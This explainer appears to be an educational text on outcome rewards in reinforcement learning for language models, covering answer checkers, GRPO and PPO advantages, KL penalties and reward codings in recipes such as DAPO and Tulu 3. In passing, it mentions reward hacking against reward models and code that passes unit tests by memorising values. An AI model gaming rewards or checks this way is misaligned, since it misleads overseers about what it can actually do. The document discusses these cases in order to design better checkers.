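# Outcome Rewards for Language Models: Final-Answer Correctness and Human Preference

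## Outcome rewards and how they train a language model

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. Later they usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. An outcome reward is a score that gives one number for the whole response.

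The reward can come from an automatic check or from a model of human judgement. If the prompt is a problem with a known answer, a program can compare the response's final answer with the stored one and return, say, +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the prompt is open-ended, such as a request for advice or a story, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict their choices and use its scores as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are typically trained with both.

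### Policies, responses and steps

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained is called the policy. When the policy is a language model, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and it answers by sampling from this distribution. A response is everything the model writes for one prompt, including any working before the final answer. The outcome reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the whole response.

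Process-based feedback scores each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome-based feedback scores only the final result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two on grade-school arithmetic in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. A process reward is more informative because it shows where the mistake is. With an outcome reward, a ten-step solution that goes wrong at step nine gets the same score as one that is nonsense from the first line. But step labels are expensive. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) could grade final answers to hard mathematics problems automatically, but they had to hire people to judge the steps, who produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

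### A sum and a letter of condolence

Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives the example prompt "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" The answer is 77. The model writes out its addition and puts the result in a box. A program then extracts the boxed result with a short pattern-matching rule and compares it with 77. Nobody has to read the working, so the check takes little effort, but a response that wrongly counts 1 as a prime and then makes an addition error that lowers the total by 1 also earns full reward.

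The prompt "Write a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died" has no stored answer to compare a response against. Two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common, and a copy of a good letter with the wrong name in it would be very bad. A program could check that the letter mentions the father and stays under 200 words, but a letter can pass any such checks and still be cold. Its quality depends on how a grieving person would take it, and the evidence for that has to come from people.

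But people can't read everything the model writes during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on the company DeepSeek's mathematics model, used about 144,000 questions in reinforcement learning and sampled 64 responses to each, so a single pass would require more than nine million scores. For letters, developers therefore have people compare a limited sample of responses, then train a preference reward model on those comparisons to score responses in their place.

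Correctness can also be checked automatically in some tasks outside mathematics. A programming task may have countless correct solutions, but unit tests (small programs that run the code on known inputs) can check any of them. Lambert, who helped coin the name RLVR, recalls that it was originally going to be "RL with Ground Truth rewards". "Verifiable" fits better because some tasks have answers that can be checked but no single true answer.

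### The update

Once the responses have scores, the algorithm changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by a rule called the policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. The advantage $A$ measures how much better this response scored than a baseline. The update makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the update is proportional to the size of $A$. Training repeats the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating many times, each time with new responses from the current policy or a very recent version of it.

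The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the expected reward, which Lambert works through in full in *Reinforcement Learning*. Training aims to raise the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Its gradient is $\sum_y r\,\nabla\pi_\theta$, and because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, that sum equals the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. There are too many possible responses to sum over, but a few dozen samples are enough to estimate the average. The reward is only a multiplier, so it doesn't need to be differentiable, and a pattern-matching rule or a set of unit tests can therefore train a neural network.

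The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the basic form of the update, the same advantage therefore multiplies the gradient for every token in a response. In a response that reaches 77, the decisive addition gets the same weight as the word "the". If the response reached 77 through two errors that cancelled out, both errors get that weight too. The method works to the extent that useful steps appear more often in high-scoring responses than in low-scoring ones. Lambert writes that the algorithm makes behaviours more likely if they are "correlated with correct answers", whether or not they cause those answers.

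### Baselines, and three ways to compute an advantage

Suppose a preference reward model gives four condolence letters the scores 7.1, 7.4, 6.9 and 7.0. An update that used the raw scores would push up the probability of all four letters by nearly the same amount, and random variation in which letters were sampled would obscure the small differences that matter. Subtracting the mean, 7.1, leaves 0, +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so the update raises the probability of the best letter and lowers the probability of the two worst.

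Subtracting a baseline $b$ that depends only on the prompt reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, meaning how much it scatters from batch to batch, without biasing the update. The baseline adds $-b\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ to the expected gradient. The sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the added term is zero. The main algorithms differ largely in how they get their baseline.

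REINFORCE, the oldest of them, uses a simple baseline, such as the average reward in the batch or a running average over past batches, and subtracts it from the reward to get the advantage. A variant, leave-one-out REINFORCE, samples several responses to each prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each one. The letter with a reward of 7.4 then has a baseline of 7.0 and an advantage of 0.4.

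Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict how much reward is still to come from any point in a response. A token's advantage measures how much better or worse the result was than that prediction. Tokens in one response can therefore have different advantages, even though these all come from the same final score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. The four letters get advantages of about 0, +1.6, −1.1 and −0.5, and every token in a letter gets that letter's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the method to remove PPO's value function, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when the only reward arrives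 at the last token.

Taking several gradient steps on one batch of responses saves effort, but after the first step the policy differs slightly from the one that wrote them. PPO and GRPO both correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a clip, which stops a token from contributing to the gradient for that batch once its ratio leaves the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, this happens to a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by a fifth. The *DeepSeekMath* run took only one step per batch, so the ratio was exactly 1 and the clip had no effect.

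These methods differ less than their names suggest. Lambert shows that the advantages in leave-one-out REINFORCE equal those in GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by $G/(G-1)$ for a group of $G$ responses. For the four letters, this factor is 4/3, so an advantage of 0.3 in GRPO becomes 0.4 in leave-one-out REINFORCE.

### Staying close to a reference model

If training maximised only expected reward and ran to the end, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Everyone who asked for that letter of condolence would get the same one. A better reward model would not prevent this, since even a perfect one would give some letter the highest score. In the sum example, all responses that end in 77 get the same top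 reward, so the optimum could be any mixture of them or just one.

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely write. PPO implementations usually subtract this cost from the reward token by token, whereas GRPO in its original form puts it in the loss as a separate term.

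This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by the sum of all these products, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities total 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that this policy maximizes the objective. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

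The easiest way to see what $\beta$ does is to compare two responses to the same prompt. At the optimum, the odds between them are the reference model's odds times $\exp\left((r_1-r_2)/\beta\right)$. For a reward gap of 1:

| $\beta$ | Factor by which the odds shift towards the better response |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one concentrates it on the highest-reward responses. The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to $\beta$ for a given reference model, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

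Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason matters much less when the reward comes from a check, because a program that compares a number with 77 stays just as accurate as the model's style drifts. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.04, but more recent practice has moved away from it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for reasoning and tool-using models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that have no penalty towards a reference model. For one of these recipes, TMax, Lambert and co-workers found that a small penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on zero.

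When $\beta$ is zero, the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes the policy that training moves toward. The policy still tends to drift less than one might expect. Lambert cites evidence that learning from its own samples, by itself, favours solutions close to the starting model.

### Three meanings of "outcome reward"

Papers use "outcome reward" and "outcome reward model" for numbers that come from quite different places.

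One kind of outcome reward is the final-answer reward, or checked final answer. An answer checker compares the last line of the response with a reference answer and returns one of two values. In its simplest form, the checker needs no training.

Another outcome reward is the output of a correctness classifier. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a model to predict the label. The trained model estimates the probability that a solution is correct without needing a reference answer, so they could use it to pick the best of 100 attempts at a new problem. Uesato and colleagues called this kind of model an "outcome-supervised reward model", or ORM. An ORM's predictions can differ from the result of the final-answer check.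 On their data, they found that the predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the individual steps than with the final-answer labels used in training, though they warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset.

Another outcome reward is the score from a preference reward model, which is trained on human comparisons of responses. The score can be any real number and is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, so 7.4 is good only if those scores are lower. It is an outcome reward in the sense that it applies to a whole response, but it need not reflect whether the response is correct.

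A response can reach the correct total, 77, through two errors that cancel out. The checker might give it +1, the classifier might give it 0.6, and the preference model might score it lower than a tidier response with the wrong total.

Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that the term ORM has been used in several ways, and work on GRPO shows how easily these are confused. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) ran GRPO with scores from a reward model trained on labels that came from checking answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) instead presents GRPO with the check itself as the reward, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if not. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also uses a rule-based checker. All three papers compute the advantage with the same formula, but a policy trained on the reward model's scores can gain from answers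 that the reward model wrongly scores as correct, while training on the check rewards only answers that the checker accepts.

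## How a final answer is scored +1 or -1

A final-answer reward reduces a response, which may run to thousands of words, to a single number. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide for developers who write answer checkers, divides the process into four steps. The checker extracts the final answer from the response, converts it and the reference answer to comparable forms, tests whether the two are equivalent, and assigns a reward based on the result.

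### One problem, four responses

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published the code and data of a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. One problem in the appendix is to find the smallest possible $x$ for real numbers $x$ and $y$ that satisfy $x^2+y^2-22x-16y+113=0$. Completing the square gives $(x-11)^2+(y-8)^2=72$, a circle centered at $(11, 8)$ with radius $6\sqrt2$, so the smallest $x$ is $11-6\sqrt2$, about 2.515.

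Suppose the reference answer is $11-6\sqrt2$, the model is prompted to put its final answer in a box, and the policy samples four responses. The first boxes $11-6\sqrt2$. The second boxes $11-\sqrt{72}$, which is the same number with the root unsimplified. The third miscopies 113 as 161 and boxes $11-2\sqrt6$. The fourth reaches the length limit while double-checking its algebra, so it has no boxed answer.

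| Final answer | Score if the strings must match exactly | Score under a symbolic test |
|---|---|---|
| $11-6\sqrt2$ | +1 | +1 |
| $11-\sqrt{72}$ | −1 | +1 |
| $11-2\sqrt6$ | −1 | −1 |
| none (cut off) | −1 | −1 |

The unfinished response gets −1, the same score as a wrong one, because the checker finds no final answer to compare. It gets this score even if $11-6\sqrt2$ appeared pages earlier in its working.

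### Finding the answer

Extraction depends on the prompt. The prompts in DAPO's dataset include an instruction to begin the last line with "Answer:". Other recipes use a box, a pair of tags around the answer, or four hash signs in front of it. Any of these works as long as a program can search for it.

A response may box an intermediate result, so NVIDIA advises taking the last marker rather than the first. In LaTeX, the typesetting language that models use for mathematics, the correct answer above is `\boxed{11-6\sqrt{2}}`, which has one pair of braces inside another. A pattern that stops at the first closing brace would extract `11-6\sqrt{2`, so a correct response would fail. NVIDIA's example code avoids this by counting opening and closing braces until they balance.

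Many checkers look only at the end of the response. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), an adaptation of DAPO's checker, keeps the last 300 characters. According to a comment in the code, the longest answer in one standard test set has 159. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) uses the same window, searching first for a number after four hash signs and then for a boxed answer. With a window this short, a response that gives the right answer and then adds a long paragraph of commentary gets the same score as one with no answer.

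When NVIDIA's adaptation finds no "Answer:" line, it substitutes the text "[INVALID]", which then fails the comparison like any other wrong answer. Because the reward is the same in both cases, NVIDIA recommends that the checker also record whether extraction succeeded. A batch full of −1s could mean that the problems are too hard, or that the model has started writing "Final answer" instead of the required "Answer:", and the two causes need different fixes.

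### Normalising and comparing

Normalisation removes differences that don't matter to the question. The rules in NVIDIA's adaptation keep only what follows the last equals sign, so "x = 5" becomes "5". They delete spaces, dollar signs and the commas in whole numbers, and they write out LaTeX shorthand, so `\sqrt2` becomes `\sqrt{2}`. They also delete certain words, mostly units such as "inches" and "dollars", but also "meals", "sue" and "childrentickets", which are presumably left over from particular word problems. Without their units, "34 inches" and "34 feet" both become "34". This is harmless if the question specified the unit, but can be a problem if the main difficulty was converting it.

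The checker then checks whether the two normalised answers are the same. Comparing strings is enough for a multiple-choice letter or a whole number. Decimals need a tolerance, and NVIDIA's example accepts two numbers that differ by no more than about one part in a million. If the reference were stored as 2.51471863, a response of 2.514719 would pass and one of 2.515 would fail. This test needs plain decimals on both sides, so it can't compare $11-\sqrt{72}$ with $11-6\sqrt2$ as written.

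The checker needs algebra to recognize equivalent answers written in different forms. *BV-Blend* (2026) uses Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses both answers into symbolic expressions and tests whether they are equivalent using a set of rules and SymPy, a computer algebra package. This test can show that $\sqrt{72}$ equals $6\sqrt2$, or that $x(x+1)$ equals $x^2+x$. It takes more computation than comparing strings, and some expressions make the simplifier hang, so NVIDIA runs it in a separate process that the system can kill.

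NVIDIA recommends using the narrowest rule that still accepts every valid answer, rather than the most powerful test everywhere, because each added tolerance is another way for a wrong answer to pass. The guide suggests testing a checker on near misses it should reject and on alternative forms it should accept.

### DAPO's rule and its integers

Yu and colleagues map the result of the comparison to a reward as follows, where $\hat y$ is the extracted answer and $y$ the reference:

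$$R(\hat y, y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat y \text{ is equivalent to } y\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The score comes from a rule rather than a reward model because training against a reward model usually leads to reward hacking. The "otherwise" case, which scores -1, includes near misses, nonsense, missing answers and correct answers that the program failed to recognise.

To make that last group smaller, Yu and colleagues selected or rewrote problems so that every answer is an integer, as in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition. Answers collected from the web come as fractions, roots and formulas, and no set of parsing rules handles all of them. A language model did the rewriting. It identified the form of the original answer, rewrote the question, solved the new version and gave the integer. They report that most of its rewrites were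 satisfactory. The resulting dataset has 17,000 problems.

In the rewritten circle problem, the answer is given in the form $k-m\sqrt n$, where $k$, $m$ and $n$ are integers, and the task is to find $k+m+n$. The reference answer is now 19, which a checker can compare with the last line of a response without processing any square roots.

The conversion also changes which responses pass. The response that found $11-6\sqrt2$ adds 11, 6 and 2, gets 19 and earns +1. The response that left the root as $\sqrt{72}$ has $m=1$ and $n=72$, so it answers 84 and earns −1. That answer follows the rewritten question, which doesn't require simplifying the root, though most solvers would do so by habit. The response that miscopied the equation and found $11-2\sqrt6$ adds 11, 2 and 6, also gets 19 and earns +1.

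The appendix contains the same mistake. It gives the original answer as $11-2\sqrt6$, which is wrong for the equation as given. The final integer is still right, but only by luck, because swapping the 2 and the 6 leaves the sum unchanged. Such cases are presumably rare, and using integers saves the checker a lot of parsing, but it does mean that a wrong answer can have the same sum as the right one.

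Even a very strict comparison is workable when the reference answers are integers. DAPO's code has an option that takes the last box in the final 100 characters and returns +1 if its contents exactly match the reference, without normalisation, and −1 otherwise. *ReSPO* (2026) uses this option on DAPO's problems, with a wrapper that tests explicitly for +1 before it assigns the reward. Python treats −1 as true, so a wrapper that only checked whether the result was true would give every wrong answer the full reward.

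### Responses that run too long

Every training run sets a maximum length, and generation stops there whether or not the model has finished. By default, Yu and colleagues gave these truncated responses a low reward. They came to see this as noise: a sound argument that needed another page got the same treatment as a bad one. They first tried leaving truncated responses out of the update altogether, which made training more stable. They then introduced a penalty that grows gradually as a response approaches the limit, and added it to the correctness reward:

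$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the hard limit of 20,480, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is a buffer of 4,096. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens.

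| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 16,384 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The response that reached the length limit on the circle problem now gets −2, which is −1 for having no answer plus −1 for its length. Correct responses score at least 0 and wrong ones at most −1, so a long correct response still scores higher than a short wrong one. If the correctness rewards were 1 and 0 instead, the same penalty would give a correct response of maximum length the same score as a short wrong one.

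*ReSPO* keeps the formula and the 4,096-token buffer in its runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, but sets the maximum length to 8,192 tokens. The penalty therefore starts at half the maximum length, which is a much stronger push towards brevity. Its runs on other models use only the +1 or −1, without the penalty.

### What other recipes pay

Many papers use values other than +1 and −1. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The value 10 came from pilot experiments and was not tuned further. A response that hits the length limit without ending gets −10, so on the circle problem the unfinished response would score −10, compared with 0 for the one with the wrong answer.

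Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe another scheme in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model. For mathematics, the accuracy reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, according to the paper's supplement. They added an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. The prompt asks for a second pair around the answer, which keeps the reasoning and the answer separate and makes both easier to inspect. In a later stage, they also rewarded the share of the reasoning written in the target language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. This lowered accuracy slightly, but they kept the reward because it made the output more readable.

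A format reward scores how an answer is presented, so its weight relative to correctness matters. *Implement Reward Function for Dataset*, in the documentation of the widely used training library verl, gives an example for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A correct answer gets 1, a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0. The 0.1 encourages the policy to mark its answers properly even on problems it can't yet solve.

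*Vero* (2026), an open recipe for models that reason about images, sets the weight at 0.2:

$$R = 0.8\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{overlong}}$$

The last term is DAPO's length penalty with an adjustable strength. The format score is 0 if the tags are missing or the reasoning is empty. For answers such as numbers and multiple-choice letters, the response must also contain exactly one box; otherwise the format score is halved. A correct answer with a second box therefore gets 0.9 instead of 1, and a wrong answer in perfect format gets 0.2.

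*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) scores a response +1 if its boxed answer is correct, −1 if it is wrong and −2 if there is no boxed answer. It adds a length penalty like DAPO's to this score.

| Recipe | Correct answer | Wrong answer, right format | Cut off at the length limit with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| *Tulu 3* | 10 | 0 | −10 |
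| Guo and colleagues, mathematics | 1 + format reward | format reward | 0 |
| verl, GSM8K example | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *Vero* | 1 | 0.2 | 0, less the length penalty |

Every scheme in this table with a format reward still gives some reward to a well-formatted wrong answer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the accuracy reward by the format reward, so a wrong answer gets 0 regardless of format. The model is meant to explain science problems to students, but early versions trained on accuracy alone tended to finish their reasoning and then state the answer with hardly any explanation. The format reward therefore depends on the length of the final explanation, both in itself and relative to the reasoning. A multiple-choice response that names the wrong letter but writes out the text of the right option gets partial credit, with an accuracy reward of 0.5.

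### Where the method came from

Developers trained models on checked answers before the name RLVR existed. Lambert counts STaR, the "self-taught reasoner" of 2022, among the earliest efforts. In STaR, the model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions. The developers keep the responses that reach the right answer, train the model on them with ordinary next-token prediction, and repeat the cycle.

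In reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient update with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline multiplies the gradient of each correct response by 1 and that of each wrong response by 0. The model therefore learns only from the correct responses, as it does when wrong responses are filtered out of the training data. With a reward of −1 for wrong responses, or with a baseline, the update also lowers the probability of wrong responses.

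In 2024, VinePPO trained models with a variant of PPO and a binary reward for correct answers to mathematics questions. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO the same year, though its rewards came from a trained model. In November, *Tulu 3* introduced the name RLVR and described the method as a simplified form of earlier approaches like STaR. Its contribution was to apply the method beyond mathematics and make it one stage in training a general-purpose model.

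Of the 29,946 training prompts in *Tulu 3*, 14,973 were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a word limit. Each type of constraint had its own checking function. The rest were math problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. For GSM8K, the checker took the last number in the response as the answer. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It was trained with GRPO, and rules determined the reward for reasoning tasks.

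### Which problems qualify

The scheme needs a problem with a short answer, and ideally only one right answer. The DeepSeek-R1 supplement lists 26,000 mathematics questions whose answers are numbers, expressions or equations, and 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The scheme also excludes many other interesting questions. For example, "Why does this method fail?" may have a definite answer, but that answer can be phrased in too many ways for a program to check it by comparing strings.

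A question with a short answer can still have several correct answers. If the question is "Name a prime greater than 100" and the reference is 101, a string comparison rejects 103. A checker can avoid this by testing whether the answer has the required property. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* does this for Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The checker confirms that the expression uses every number once and evaluates to the target, so any valid solution gets full marks.

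Unit tests apply this idea to code. In Lambert's example, the tests check that a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A common rule gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, while other recipes give a reward proportional to the number passed. A program that had memorised those three values would also pass, so the choice of tests matters a good deal.

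The DeepSeek-R1 supplement describes one way to get better tests. For 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, the team had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. They used known correct submissions to discard invalid tests, then kept the tests that exposed flaws in known incorrect submissions. They also used bugs from real software projects, where a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's own unit tests.

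Proofs can't be scored by checking a boxed answer, but they can be scored with a formal proof checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Lean and Isabelle among the possible checkers. The model writes its proof in a formal language and a program verifies every step, so the reward can be 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. Two errors therefore can't cancel out, as they can in a calculation where only the final answer is checked. Someone still has to state the theorem correctly in the formal language first.

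A verifiable reward can reject a correct response, though the *Guide* also argues that it can fail only by accepting one that isn't genuinely correct. String comparison, for example, rejected the correct response that boxed $11-\sqrt{72}$. Such rejections are more likely when answers are more complicated than a number, so *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the response's answer matches the reference. The check then includes a learned model, but its task is much narrower than a preference reward model's because it only needs to compare two answers.

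## What the choice of reward values does to training

Some recipes score a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1, while others use 1 and 0. GRPO computes the same advantages from both codings because it standardises rewards within each group. The codings can lead to different results when an algorithm skips that step, especially if it also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model.

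### One group under both codings

Suppose the policy samples eight responses to a problem and two of them are correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. With +1 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866. The table gives the number that multiplies each response's gradient in three versions of the update.

| Version of the update | Right, 1/0 | Wrong, 1/0 | Right, +1/−1 | Wrong, +1/−1 |
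|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised, as in GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Mean subtracted | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Raw reward, no baseline | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

If $r$ is the 1/0 reward, the +1/−1 reward is $2r-1$. Subtracting the mean removes the −1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 2. Standardising therefore gives the same result for any two values, as long as the right answer gets the higher one. The 10 and 0 of *Tulu 3* would also become +1.73 and −0.58 if an algorithm standardised them. With a third value, such as a separate reward for declining to answer, the result also depends on the spacing between the values.

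With mean subtraction alone, using +1/−1 rewards instead of 1/0 doubles every advantage, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to doubling the learning rate. This usually matters little because the common optimisers Adam and AdamW divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so a constant factor mostly cancels. The factor does matter if the loss contains another term that doesn't scale with the rewards, such as a KL penalty.

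With raw rewards, the model learns only from the two right answers under 1/0, as in STaR, and from all eight responses under +1/−1. But averaged over many samples, the two codings push in the same direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2r-1)\nabla\log\pi\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla\log\pi\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi\right]$$

The last term is zero for the same reason that a baseline doesn't bias the update, so the expected gradients differ only by a factor of two. Because probabilities sum to 1, raising the probability of right answers already lowers the total probability of wrong ones.

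The codings differ in how noisy the gradient estimate is. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (Gu, Han et al., 2026) describes +1/−1 as the 1/0 reward with a fixed baseline of 0.5, rescaled. A baseline generally reduces noise most when it is close to the average reward. If right and wrong responses have gradients of about the same size, a baseline of 0.5 gives less noise than no baseline when the policy succeeds on more than 25% of its attempts. On harder problems, 1/0 is less noisy.

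### Reward size against a KL penalty

The size of the reward matters more when the objective includes a KL penalty with a fixed $\beta$ and nothing rescales the rewards. The rewards for a right and a wrong answer differ by 1 under the 1/0 coding and by 2 under +1/−1, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by $\exp(1/\beta)$ in the first case and $\exp(2/\beta)$ in the second.

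If a reference model solves a problem 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3) and $\beta=1$, 1/0 rewards multiply the odds by 2.72, giving odds of 0.91 and a success rate of about 48%. Rewards of +1/−1 multiply them by 7.39, giving odds of 2.46 and a success rate of about 71%. With the much smaller $\beta$ of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, either coding would put the optimum very close to 100%, so the choice would hardly matter.

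### How standardising weights hard and easy problems

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what GRPO's advantages look like when the reward has only two values. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a problem. A 1/0 reward then has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so a right answer gets $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and a wrong one gets $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. These simplify to

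$$A_{\text{right}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

| Right answers in a group of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

On a hard problem, training strongly pushes up the probability of the rare success and weakly pushes down the probability of each of the many failures. On an easy problem, it strongly pushes down the probability of the rare failure.

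Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts relative to the others. In a group of eight answers with one right, the total magnitude of the advantages is 44% of that in an evenly split group with mean subtraction alone, and 66% after standardising. In large groups, the division multiplies the gradient of the success rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a rise from 1% to 2% on a hard problem counts about four times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%.

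Gu and colleagues tested whether this weighting helps. They replaced the square roots in Mroueh's formulas with two adjustable exponents, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Setting both to 0 gives values of +1 and −1 on every problem, and setting both to 0.5 gives GRPO. On two small Qwen models (open models from Alibaba), raising either exponent from 0 to 0.5 improved test accuracy.

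The two changes seem to help in different ways. Giving more weight to rare successes reduced the number of problems on which every response failed and kept the policy's output more varied. The change for wrong answers made the output less varied but still improved accuracy. Gu and colleagues explain that wrong responses often share long stretches of sound reasoning with right ones. A full −1 penalty makes those stretches less likely too, whereas GRPO reduces the penalty to −0.38 when only one response in eight is right. The benefit disappeared when they raised the exponent for wrong answers to 0.75, which they attribute to penalties on hard problems becoming too weak.

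### Where the success rate settles

Mroueh also asks where repeated GRPO updates lead if there is a KL penalty. In an idealised version of training, each round measures the current success rate, computes the advantages from it, and moves the policy all the way to the optimum of the penalised objective. The gap between the two advantages is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the success rate $p_n$ after round $n$ satisfies

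$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

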